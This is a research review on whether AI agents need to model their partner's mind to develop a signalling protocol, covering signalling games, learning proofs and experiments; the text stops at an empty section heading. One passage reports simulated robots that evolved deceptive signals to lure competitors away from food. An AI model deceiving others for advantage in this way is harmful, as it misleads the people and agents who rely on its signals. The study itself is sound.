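# Does Useful Communication Between AI Agents Require Modelling the Partner's Mind?

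## What the question asks and how communication is measured

Emergent communication is a signalling system that agents develop through learning, without anyone giving them the meanings. In the usual experiment, one artificial agent can see a fact that another needs, such as which of two doors has a prize behind it, and a channel between them carries a handful of symbols. The symbols mean nothing at first. After many thousands of rounds, some pairs have settled on a protocol, which is a mapping from situations to messages and from messages to responses, while other pairs' symbols are still noise. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reviews the field and lists theory of mind, the modelling of other agents' cognitive states, among four properties common to the field's experiments. It is harder to say whether such modelling explains why some pairs develop a protocol and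 others don't.

### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis gave the problem its standard form in 1969. His signalling game has sets of states, signals and acts. One state occurs at random. The sender sees it and chooses a signal, then the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players get the same payoff when the receiver chooses it, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

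*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a minimal numerical example of communication. The game has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and both players earn 1 when the receiver's act matches the state. Without a channel, the receiver can only guess, and the players average 0.5 each. With a code in which the first signal means state A and the second means state B, they each earn 1. The reversed code works equally well and nothing in the game favours either, so agents from separate training runs may not understand each other. Researchers check for this with cross-play, testing agents with partners they did not train with.

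The same game also has a useless equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. If the sender's signals are unrelated to the state, the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender loses nothing by sending noise. This is an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a training run that ends in babbling has converged, but to the wrong equilibrium, and that a larger channel will not fix it.

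How much agents can communicate depends heavily on how closely their payoffs align. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a sender who wants the receiver's action to be a distance *b*, the bias, above the true state, which is a point between 0 and 1. An equilibrium can sustain *N* distinct messages only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.05 allows at most three messages, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and at 0.25 messages carry no information. So when agents with conflicting rewards fail to communicate, that is weak evidence about whether they needed to model each other, because they may have had nothing they could credibly say.

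### Why babbling can last

Most of the agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) describes this as learning by trial and error which action to choose in each situation to collect the most reward over time. An agent's policy gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that were followed by reward. Sending a symbol is one of these actions. In the simplest version, each agent treats the other as part of its surroundings, which keep changing because the other agent is learning too.

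This sets up the joint discovery problem, in which a sender gains nothing from consistent signals until a receiver listens, and the receiver gains nothing from listening until the signals are consistent. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out that in some tasks, slight regularity on one side does not break this deadlock. If a task has a single best policy without communication, a receiver should ignore any sender whose signals are close enough to random.

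The two doors show why. Suppose the prize is behind the left door nine times in ten, so a receiver that always opens that door scores 0.9. The sender then starts signalling and sends the matching symbol 80% of the time. When the symbol for "right" arrives, the prize is still more likely to be behind the left door, because that symbol coincides with a left-hand prize in 18% of all rounds and a right-hand prize in only 8%. Following the symbols raises the receiver's score only once the sender is more than 90% reliable, but while the receiver ignores them, greater reliability doesn't increase the sender's reward. Training often makes this worse, because designers commonly reward randomness to keep agents exploring, which makes the sender less reliable.

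Eccles and colleagues measured how often agents fail to learn to communicate. A speaker saw an image of a handwritten digit and chose one of 20 messages. A listener saw a second digit and the message, and had to name the sum. In 50 training runs with ordinary reinforcement learning, no pair scored higher than is possible without a channel. The researchers then added a term to the speaker's training objective that favoured different messages in different situations, and pairs learned a useful protocol in 98% of runs. With only a term that encouraged the listener to act differently on different messages, the figure was 88%. With both terms, it was 100%. It was therefore usually enough to encourage one agent to use the channel before doing so improved the score. Neither term contains a prediction about the partner. The speaker's term depends on the speaker's own messages and experience, and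 the listener's term on the listener's own choices with and without the message.

### What an agent might represent about its partner

The idea that communication needs more than two habits that happen to fit comes largely from the philosophy of language. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished the way spots mean measles from the way three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. Spots cannot mean measles if the patient has no measles, but three rings still mean that the bus is full when the conductor rings them by mistake. Grice held that the second kind of meaning requires the speaker to intend to produce a belief in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". In his example, a photograph would persuade a man of his wife's affair even if he came across it by accident, but a drawing would persuade him only if he thought the person who drew it was telling him something.

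Grice analysed what it is for a speaker to mean something. His analysis leaves open how a working code comes about, which is an empirical question. Labash and colleagues summarise the tradition that followed Grice as holding that understanding others' intentions is necessary for meaningful communication to emerge, but this doesn't follow from his analysis. A pair of agents in Lewis's game can earn the full payoff while meeting none of Grice's conditions.

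The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and others, and called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and attributing them yields predictions of behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man struggling to get at bananas, then had her choose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, with all three errors on one problem. Premack and Woodruff thought she attributed both a purpose and knowledge to the man, but conceded that the experiment could not exclude two simpler explanations. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence, or she might have understood the man's purpose and picked what she would have done herself. The same ambiguity affects later primate research.

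For artificial agents, the broader term is partner model, which covers anything inside an agent that predicts its partner. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define such a model as a function that takes some of an interaction's observed history and predicts some property of the other agent. Predicting that property can be undemanding or very demanding, as the two-door game illustrates.

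| What the sender predicts | What it could do with the prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Repeat whichever symbols reward has followed |
| Behaviour | Expect that symbol 1 will send the receiver to the left door |
| Rewards | Expect a receiver that earns more from left-hand prizes to lean left |
| Knowledge or ignorance | Stay silent when the receiver has already seen the prize |
| False beliefs | Send a correction when the prize has moved since the receiver looked |
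| Beliefs about beliefs | Expect the receiver to read silence as "the sender thinks I know" |

Fictitious play, a 1951 method that Albrecht and Stone describe, belongs in the second row. Each player counts the other's past moves and expects the same frequencies again, without representing any mental state. Theory of mind here means representing another agent's goals, knowledge, ignorance or beliefs and using them to predict what it will do. It begins somewhere in the third row, where an agent treats predicted rewards as its partner's goals. Premack and Woodruff allowed for a version that covers only goals, "a theory of mind restricted to purpose".

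Psychologists dispute the order of the next two rows. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, cite ample developmental research in which children track who has had access to an event before they track false beliefs. Airenti (2015), in *Theory of mind*, reports that children pass the classical false-belief test at around four, but that in tests of spontaneous reactions, 15-month-olds already seem to expect a person to act on a mistaken belief. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, in *Knowledge before belief* (2020), treat representing knowledge as the more basic capacity. A reply, *Evolutionary foundations of knowledge and belief attribution in nonhuman primates* (2021), argues from eye-movement tests on apes and macaques that both capacities are old. The table therefore ranks these abilities by how much an agent has to represent, which may differ from the order in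 which they evolved or appear in childhood.

Behaviour alone often fails to show which row an agent belongs in. Labash and colleagues trained an agent to fetch food in a grid world where a dominant agent might be watching. The agent lost 1,000 points for taking food the dominant could see and gained 1,000 for taking hidden food. It learned to pass simple versions of the test. It could be described as tracking what the dominant saw, or as following a learned rule about the dominant's position and orientation and the food's position. Its score would be the same either way.

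### Three claims and what would count against them

Albrecht and Stone write that when agents have no agreed protocol, modelling the others is "a key requirement for effective collaboration". In the same survey, they mention methods by which agents learn to coordinate without building any such model. Both remarks can be right, because calling something a "requirement" can be a much stronger or weaker claim.

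The strongest claim is the necessity claim, that no informative protocol can arise without a partner model. One clear counterexample would refute it. But it is hard to show that an agent has no partner model, since a large network may have learned to predict its partner without being explicitly trained to. Proofs about learners too simple to contain such a model are therefore unusually important evidence.

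The discovery claim is that partner models make a protocol more likely to arise, or make it arise faster, but are not strictly required. Testing this takes many runs of otherwise matched agents, with and without the model. The claim fails if both groups find protocols equally often and equally fast. The baseline must also be stronger than unaided agents. Eccles and colleagues went from no successes to complete success without any partner model, so if a partner model beats plain reinforcement learning, that may only show that agents do better with some kind of help than with none.

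According to the tailoring claim, a protocol can arise without partner models, but fitting messages to what a particular partner doesn't know requires them. It would be evidence against this claim if an agent with no partner model told an ignorant partner more than an informed one, and kept doing so with new partners and in new situations. The new cases matter because an agent can learn to signal whenever its partner faces away from the prize, which looks like sensitivity to ignorance until someone tests a partner that faces away but has already seen the prize.

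Each of the three claims needs to specify which row of the table it refers to. The claim that communication requires some prediction of the partner's behaviour is far more modest than the claim that it requires understanding that others can hold false beliefs.

### Telling communication from its appearance

Testing any of these claims means knowing when communication has happened. A message is informative if it reduces uncertainty about something the receiver cannot see. It is useful if, in addition, it changes the receiver's action and raises reward. The standard measure of the first property is the mutual information between the state *S* and the message *M*:

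$$I(S;M)=\sum_{s,m}p(s,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,m)}{p(s)\,p(m)}$$

In another version of the two-door example, the prize is equally likely to be behind either door, and the sender gives the matching signal 80% of the time. The message reduces the receiver's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits, so it conveys about 0.28 bits. A receiver that follows the signal finds the prize 80% of the time instead of half the time. A receiver that always opens the left door still finds it half the time, so the message doesn't help that pair. In the lopsided version, where the prize is on the left nine times in ten, the same sender conveys about 0.10 bits, but even an ideal receiver could not use them to find the prize more often.

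*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) turned this gap into the field's basic distinction between positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling when its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening when another agent's message changes its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues found that most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

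Their experiment produced signalling with almost no listening. In each round, two agents whose interests only partly coincided saw a new random table of payoffs, exchanged symbols and then acted simultaneously. With two actions each, an agent's message carried 0.20 units of information about its own next action, compared with 0.001 for random messages. (The paper's entropy figures imply natural logarithms, so 0.20 units is about 0.29 bits, close to the figure for the 80% sender above.) Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs while replacing every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The senders' messages still carried 0.20 units, and average reward hardly changed (1.42 against 1.43). When the researchers varied the message in pairs trained without this replacement, the other agent's choice barely changed in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

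The regularity arose because the same internal layers produced both the action and the message, so the message reflected the upcoming action. With a separate network for messages, the figure fell to 0.03. Receivers had little to gain from the messages, because both sides could see the payoff table, which alone predicted the opponent's move about as well as the table and message together. These games are therefore a poor model of Lewis's, where the sender has private information to convey. Lowe and colleagues did not suggest that this failure is common, but they showed that a correlation between messages and behaviour can look like communication even when the receiver makes almost no use of the messages.

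Lowe and colleagues proposed an interventional measure, the causal influence of communication, which changes the message while holding everything else the receiver sees fixed, and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions shift. Holding the rest fixed matters because a simple correlation between messages and replies can miss real communication. Suppose a sender truthfully announces its move, and the best reply also depends on the payoff table. Across different tables, a receiver that listens perfectly may still choose each action half the time after each message, and the correlation would then be zero.

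The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports that high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient for listening, "and thus communication". Treating influence as sufficient for communication is too generous, since a receiver can react strongly to noise. Eccles and colleagues note that most ways of making actions depend on messages do harm, and when they rewarded speakers for influence in the digit task, none of 50 runs succeeded. A later survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), counts a message as heard even if the receiver processes it and then disregards it. The stricter definition, which requires influence, is more helpful for deciding whether a message was useful.

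Experiments can intervene on either the sender's state or the messages the receiver gets. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) changes the sender's state and checks whether its usual message changes too. Eccles and colleagues changed the messages in a game where a "finder" can locate treasure but not reach it and a "collector" can reach it but not easily find it. They replaced the finder's messages with the symbol most closely tied to one tunnel. In a typical run, the collector then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone, which is good evidence that the symbol was directing it.

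The obvious way to test whether agents rely on communication is to silence the channel, but the result is easy to misread. Neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so reward may drop simply because blank messages are unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues advise training separate agents from scratch without a channel. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a study of route-finding by many agents, instead shuffles real messages among agents, which keeps the inputs looking normal. It also notes that all such tests on already trained agents measure only what the learned policies rely on, and that agents trained without the messages might have found another way to do the task.

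The remaining measure is reward, which most experiments report. Lowe and colleagues hold that if adding a channel raises reward, the agents must be transmitting some kind of information through it. Garrido-Merchán says that a higher return does not by itself distinguish an informative protocol from babbling agents that coordinate by other means. Recent results from language models favour this stricter view. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied models that pass internal states to each other instead of text. On a set of mathematics problems, the channel raised one small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. When the receiver got a message that the sender had produced for a different problem, 8.33 of those points remained. On an easier set, the channel lowered accuracy by only one point, because a loss of 6.17 points from receiving any message at all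 was mostly offset by a gain of 5.17 from receiving the right one. Zhang and Emu also compare the sender's message with one that the receiver generates for itself using the same amount of computation, because the receiver might have worked out even content about the right problem alone.

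## Mathematical models of two agents learning to signal

*Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* (Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, 2006) is an early and explicit defence of the claim that communication requires modelling the partner's mind. The researchers reduced the problem to two agents, two facts and two signals so that they could calculate what each agent gains by talking. Their explanation of why agents give up on communication is convincing, but their results don't support a claim as strong as the one in the title. Mathematicians have since proved that much simpler learners can find a code without modelling each other.

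### Why agents stop talking when talk has a price

Agent A is in state 1 or state 2, with equal probability, and agent B has to guess which. A can send X, send Y or stay silent, and B can listen or not. Both agents receive +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. Sending a signal lowers A's payoff by *c*<sub>A</sub>, and listening lowers B's by *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both reductions are below 1, so each agent would gain from a reliable code.

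Six probabilities describe everything the agents do. A speaks with probability α. When it speaks, it sends X with probability *p*₁ in state 1 and *p*₂ in state 2. B listens with probability β. It guesses "state 1" with probability *q*<sub>X</sub> after hearing X and *q*<sub>Y</sub> after hearing Y. If A is silent or B isn't listening, B guesses at random, and the expected reward is zero.

Now suppose A speaks and B listens. In state 1, B guesses correctly with probability *q*<sub>Y</sub> + *p*₁(*q*<sub>X</sub> − *q*<sub>Y</sub>). In state 2, B wrongly guesses "state 1" with probability *q*<sub>Y</sub> + *p*₂(*q*<sub>X</sub> − *q*<sub>Y</sub>). A guess that is right with probability *r* earns 2*r* − 1 on average. When we average the two states, everything cancels except (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*q*<sub>X</sub> − *q*<sub>Y</sub>). A speaks while B listens in a fraction αβ of rounds, so the payoff they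 share, before costs, is

$$\alpha\beta\,(p_1-p_2)(q_X-q_Y)$$

(The displayed equations in the paper carry an extra factor of 2. That must be a slip, since it would let the agents average 2 in a game whose top prize is 1, but it doesn't alter the argument.)

The first bracket is the sender's gap, or how differently A signals in the two states. The second is the receiver's gap, or how differently B responds to the two signals. A perfect code makes both gaps 1, and the reversed code makes both −1. The payoff multiplies the gaps, so each agent has little incentive to widen its own while the other's is small, which is the joint discovery problem.

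The cost, however, is there in full from the first round. A's net reward is

$$R_A=\alpha\,\big[\beta\,(p_1-p_2)(q_X-q_Y)-c_A\big]$$

and whenever the bracket is negative, A does better by speaking less. Take β = 0.75 and both gaps at 0.1. Speaking then pays only if it costs less than 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0075, although with a finished code it would bring the same sender 0.75. At a cost of 0.1, A's learning lowers α long before the signals mean much. B faces the same calculation with its own cost, and each agent's withdrawal makes the channel worth less to the other. They learn silence before they learn meanings.

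The starting conditions in the simulations were about this bad. Lőrincz and colleagues drew the two *p*s and two *q*s at random between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither gap could exceed 0.2, and a sender's first messages were worth at most 0.03. In half of all possible starts, the gaps have opposite signs, so listening to a message makes the guess slightly worse.

### Six methods of learning

Lőrincz and colleagues compared six methods, averaging results over 1,000 runs of at most 1,000 rounds each. Both α and β started at 0.75. A run counted as a success once the pair had guessed correctly in 100 consecutive rounds.

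| Method | How the agents learn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both calculate how their expected reward would change and adjust in small steps | Success becomes rarer as costs rise |
| 2 | Both adjust in small steps from the rewards they actually receive | Better than method 1, but fails at high cost |
| 3 | A uses a 1-step model, B adjusts in small steps | One modelling agent is enough |
| 4 | Both use 1-step models | Fast agreement, even at high cost |
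| 5 | A uses a 2-step model, B a 1-step model | Agreement one round after about ten rounds of observation |
| 6 | Both use 2-step models | Agreement in about half of runs, very fast when it comes |

An agent with a 1-step model counts how often its partner has listened and what the partner did after each signal, then plays the best reply to those frequencies. If B guesses "state 1" even slightly more often after X than after Y, A sends X in state 1 and Y in state 2 every time. So a tiny accidental gap between B's responses to the two signals immediately becomes a gap of 1 between how often A sends X in state 1 and in state 2.

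If agent A has a 2-step model, it assumes that its partner B is a 1-step modeller, which adapts to whatever it sees. A therefore looks at its own habits instead of B's. If A happens to have sent X a little more often in state 1, it makes that a firm rule and expects B to follow, as a 1-step partner would. When both agents use 2-step models, the deeper model makes things worse because each agent is wrong about its partner. Each makes its own habit firm and waits for the other to adapt. They have a code at once if their habits happen to match, but otherwise neither gives way, which explains the success rate of about 50%.

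### How much of a mind the agents modelled

These agents predict how often the partner will take part, how it responds to each signal and, with a 2-step model, which response would earn it the most after costs. These predictions of behaviour and rewards belong in the lower-demand rows of the table in the previous section. None of the six methods represents what the partner knows or believes. Lőrincz and colleagues call the ability to sense a partner's rewards "emotional intelligence" and argue that communication depends on it, but their published rule for the 1-step sender uses only B's estimated behaviour and A's own cost, not the partner's reward.

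The comparison has another problem. The paper describes method 1 as agents not modelling each other, but according to the pseudo-code, these agents also estimate the partner's probabilities from observed frequencies, which they need to calculate expected reward. Methods 1 and 4 therefore start from the same kind of prediction and differ in how the agent uses it. In method 1 the agent takes a small step, while in method 4 it jumps straight to a consistent code.

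The 1-step rule also makes A persist in signalling. Under this rule, A stays silent only if twice B's estimated probability of listening is less than A's cost. At the starting value of 0.75 that threshold is 1.5, which is higher than any permitted cost, so A keeps talking. A true best reply would take account of the receiver's gap. With a gap of 0.1, A would speak only at costs below 0.075, which is ten times the small-step learner's threshold but still low. The modelling agents did well partly because their rule gave the channel the value it would have if a code were already in place. A designer could build in that optimism without any partner model, and the training terms that Eccles and colleagues used on neural networks had a similar effect.

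Lőrincz and colleagues also report exceptions that count against the necessity claim. Agents without 1-step or 2-step models sometimes succeeded when the penalty for communicating was small. If one agent stops learning, it acts as a teacher, because its behaviour stays fixed long enough for the other to learn it. Agents using SARSA also reached agreement when both received the same reward, though very slowly. SARSA is an ordinary learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value.

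The paper explains that last success by saying that a shared reward turns the task into a standard single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán shows that this is true only for a central planner who picks both agents' moves. Two separate learners must still arrive at the same code. Learners using SARSA did so anyway, so a shared reward can be enough in practice even where the theory offers no guarantee.

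A version of the discovery claim still holds. When sending a message carries a penalty and both agents learn at similar speeds, an agent that predicts its partner's behaviour and commits to a reply finds a code faster than small-step learners do, and finds one at penalties where they fail.

### A code from nothing but urns

A 2009 proof settles the general question of whether useful communication requires modelling the partner's mind. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed a version of Lewis's game with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for signal A and one for signal B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball per act. Each player chooses by drawing a ball at random from the urn for the state or signal they observe. Both players then return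 their balls, and after a success each adds another of the same kind to the same urn.

If the first round happens to succeed with state 2, signal A and act 2, the sender will then use signal A in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the receiver will respond to signal A with act 2 with probability 2/3. This chance success raises their probability of success in the next round from 1/2 to 37/72, or about 51.4%.

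Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100%, and that each of the two possible codes wins half the time. Their proof follows the proportions of the sender's four kinds of ball. If *x*<sub>1A</sub> is the share of balls for signal A in state 1, and so on, the key quantity is

$$Q=x_{1A}\,x_{2B}-x_{1B}\,x_{2A}$$

When *Q* is zero, the signal is unrelated to the state, which is called babbling. If *Q* is slightly positive, it tends to grow, which leads to one code. If it is slightly negative, it tends to fall, which leads to the other. At exactly zero, *Q* has no average tendency to move in either direction, but the random draws keep moving it away from zero, so the probability that it stays there forever is zero.

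These learners are agents only in a minimal sense. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues note that players who learn this way need to observe only their own payoffs, and may not even know that anyone else is playing. The receiver's urn for signal A records only which of the receiver's own acts have been rewarded after that signal. The urn does come to reflect which states the sender uses the signal for, so in a loose sense it predicts the sender's behaviour. But the receiver never uses it to work out what the sender will do, and it doesn't represent the sender's goals or knowledge. An informative and useful protocol can therefore arise without theory of mind.

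The urn model avoids the trap that Lőrincz and colleagues described because sending a message carries no penalty, neither agent can opt out, and a failed round leaves the urns unchanged. The proof also concerns the limit of endless play, while the earlier simulations stopped after 1,000 rounds. Argiento and colleagues mention slow convergence as a general difficulty with such systems.

More recent work on learning in games helps explain why message costs matter so much. An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by making any change. When signals are free, babbling, in which signals reveal nothing and are ignored, is not strict, because the sender loses nothing by varying its signals. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, proved that an equilibrium in which signals reveal the state is stable, in the sense that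 it draws in nearby learners, if and only if it is strict. In their experiments, standard learning algorithms also converged to most of the strict equilibria in which signals reveal nothing. When speaking and listening both reduce an agent's payoff, mutual silence becomes strict, because an agent that speaks to nobody or listens to nothing loses payoff and gains nothing. The small accidents that would start a code among urn learners then die out. The proof also applies only to agents that start close enough to a working code, so it does not explain how agents first find one.

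### Unequal odds and more than two states

Huttegger and colleagues call the case of two equally likely states and two signals "very special". When the odds are equal, any correlation between signal and state, however weak, is immediately worth following. This is no longer true when one state is more common, as in the lopsided two-door game. Argiento and colleagues report simulations with unequal odds in which urn learners ended up with a receiver that ignores the signal. Huttegger and colleagues describe the same outcome in models of evolution, where more successful strategies spread through a large population. In these models, a range of starting points leads to receivers that always choose the act for the likelier state. Random mutation can still produce signalling, depending on how the mutation rates of senders and receivers compare.

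With three or more equally likely states, the usual failure is a milder one that game theorists call partial pooling. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example with three states and three signals. The sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver guesses between acts 1 and 2 after signal 1, and chooses act 3 after either of the others. They succeed two-thirds of the time. If the sender alone switches to a separate signal for each state, the receiver still answers signal 2 with act 3, so they always fail in state 2 and their success rate drops to one-half. The agents therefore face the joint discovery problem again, even though their code already partly works.

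Argiento and colleagues left open whether urn learners could settle on an imperfect code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that they can. For any number of states and signals, the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but the learners have a positive probability of settling on any code in which the states and signals fall into separate groups, each containing only one state or only one signal. With equally likely states, the success rate of such a code is the number of groups divided by the number of states. A code with one group fewer than the number of states therefore succeeds three-quarters of the time with four states and seven-eighths of the time with eight.

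Simulations suggest that such flaws are common. In 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, Barrett and Zollman found that urn learners fell short of near-perfect signalling in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. Every system still did better than chance, so these failures are incomplete protocols. An experimenter who checked only whether messages were informative would count them as successes.

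A partner model does not automatically fix this. In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, Bhatt and Buro (2021) tested learners on 1,000 random payoff tables with three states and another 1,000 with 32. One kind of sender learned to predict the receiver's responses and chose the message with the highest expected payoff. It often got stuck, because the best message to send to a receiver that responds poorly can be one that reinforces those responses. Training the agents in turns, with one held fixed while the other learned, worked fairly well but failed in some games for the same reason. This is a limit on the "teacher" that Lőrincz and colleagues describe, since a fixed partner can also teach a poor code.

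The sender that did best asked which message would make its state easiest to infer. It reached the best possible code in nearly every run. It worked this out for an ideal receiver who knew its signalling habits, while the actual receiver was an ordinary reinforcement learner about which it collected no data. Bhatt and Buro attribute its success to the way the rule forces the sender to use the whole channel, whatever the current rewards. Whether to call that a partner model is debatable. (Later experiments build fuller versions of such reasoning into agents.)

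Some fixes change only how an agent learns from its own successes and failures, and don't require it to consider its partner. When Barrett and Zollman had learners add two balls after a success and remove one after a failure, the share of eight-state runs that ended in the highest band of success rates rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Rules that gradually discount old experience also helped. Both changes let a learner abandon a habit that had worked only some of the time.

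A listener that tracks its partner closely can also make a signalling system easier to discover. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) paired a simple reinforcement-learning sender with a receiver that always knows the sender's current habits and responds to them optimally. There were 21 states spaced along a line, and both agents wanted the receiver's action to be as close as possible to the state. Starting from pure babbling, all 1,000 simulated pairs reached at least 98% of the possible gain. They succeeded because, when the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in one state, the receiver's response to that message immediately shifts towards that state. This increases the sender's reward for using the message there, so the sender repeats it. The receiver models only the sender's behaviour, and the sender doesn't model the receiver at all.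 The result isn't directly comparable with the eight-state urns, because they gave no reward for near misses, which were rewarded almost fully here.

The pairs never reached full accuracy in those runs, even when the sender started with a perfect code. Because the sender sometimes experimented, the receiver partly discounted every message and chose an action nearer the middle of the range. The sender then learned to exaggerate, which made the messages for extreme states less distinct. When experimentation decreased very slowly, the pairs nearly always reached the perfect code.

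### When the agents want different things

In all the models so far, the agents agree on what a good outcome is. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender can convey when the sender and receiver disagree, assuming they know each other's preferences and reason perfectly. In the standard example, the state *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver's ideal action is *x*, the sender's is *x* + *b*, and each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and its own ideal.

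Exact reports cannot last. If the receiver took them at face value, the sender would add *b* to every report, the receiver would learn to subtract it, and the sender would add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains *x*. The receiver then picks the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would prefer to move the boundary. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the shortest has length ℓ, the lengths of *N* intervals add up to

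$$N\ell+2bN(N-1)=1$$

Since ℓ has to be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1, which is the limit on distinct messages given earlier.

With *b* = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds by choosing 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 is indifferent between the messages because it wants the receiver to choose 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices. The messages reduce the receiver's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, the lowest in any equilibrium. Better modelling of the partner wouldn't help, because the players already understand each other's preferences perfectly. The receiver doesn't believe more precise claims because it knows what the sender wants.

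Message costs can help in this situation, although they hurt agents who share a goal. Huttegger and colleagues discuss Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which every candidate wants to look qualified. If the signal is free, everyone sends it, so it carries no information. If it costs enough that only qualified candidates send it, employers can trust it. But in evolutionary versions of the model, the equilibrium in which nobody signals is always stable, and in simulations surprisingly few starting points led to fully honest signals. More led to a less costly mixture of honest and dishonest signalling that still carried some information.

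Crawford and Sobel's limit applies to equilibria, and learners may never reach one. When Calvano and colleagues gave their sender a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, its signalling never settled. It used a single message for most of the highest states. For lower states, it kept learning to send the message for a slightly higher one, the receiver kept adjusting, and the meanings rotated among the messages. At any moment the messages were still highly informative, and both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues describe something similar in small evolving populations, whose members inherit their strategies and model nobody. In one game whose only equilibria are uninformative, such a population spent 57% of its time signalling perfectly.

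The rotating code that Calvano and colleagues found depends on the receiver keeping up with every change. They conjecture that if the receiver adapted more slowly than the sender, the sender would respond to habits the receiver had already dropped, and communication could collapse into babbling.

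## Trained agents that are given no partner model

The urn learners only had to match signals to states. Agents that move through an environment have to learn to find things, act on them and signal at the same time, and the reward for a good message may arrive many steps later. Some still develop a protocol. None of the agents in the experiments below has a component built to predict its partner, so something else must have started their protocols.

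### Robots with thirty connections

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Its controller had ten inputs (red and blue light in four directions, plus contact with food and with poison) wired directly to three outputs, two for its tracks and one for the light. A genome of 240 bits set the strengths of the 30 connections. The robot's only memory was a trace of its last contact with food or poison, which faded within a few seconds.

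The robots foraged in colonies of ten and evolved over 500 generations, with the best performers supplying the genomes for each new generation. In one condition, the members of a colony were genetically identical and the researchers selected whole colonies. In 12 of the 20 repetitions, the robots evolved to light up near food and approach blue light. In the other eight they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. Populations that signalled food scored higher (about 260 points against 197), but no population switched from one signalling system to the other in the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have disrupted communication.

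When the robots were unrelated and the researchers selected the best individuals, signalling became deceptive. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, so a robot that signalled near it risked losing its own place. These robots evolved to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 populations they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random and gathered at the food, so there was more blue light there. Approaching blue light would then have helped robots find food before they evolved to signal about it, and lighting up elsewhere later drew competitors away. In a separate experiment, robots that could only flash at random did evolve to approach blue light. This deception does not require any robot to represent what another believes, and a controller this small could hardly do so.

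Accidental crowding had given receivers a reason to respond before there was a code. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, tried to produce the same effect on purpose. In their analysis, a speaker gives up a reward *u* whenever it signals, and a listener must guess which of *n* equally likely facts is true. Without signals, the pair earns an average reward of α = *u* + 1/*n*. A pair that starts signalling will outperform the best silent pair only if its signals lead to the right guess more often than α. With four facts and *u* = 0.5, a new code has to produce right guesses more than 75% of the time from the start. But if the environment already emits useful signals, the listener learns to respond to those, and a speaker then only has to copy them.

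One experiment used a grid world where two agents had to meet on a resource to collect it, and the resources sometimes emitted signals. Under reinforcement learning, rewards rose earliest when the agents used the same five signals as the resources. But those agents finished with the lowest average reward (8.51, against 9.84 with no signals in common), probably because a listener couldn't tell its partner from a resource. Sharing a single signal gave the highest average, 11.90. The ranking is uncertain because the runs with no shared signals varied so widely, but using the resources' signals did seem to help agents early in training.

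### Sending the receiver's errors back to the sender

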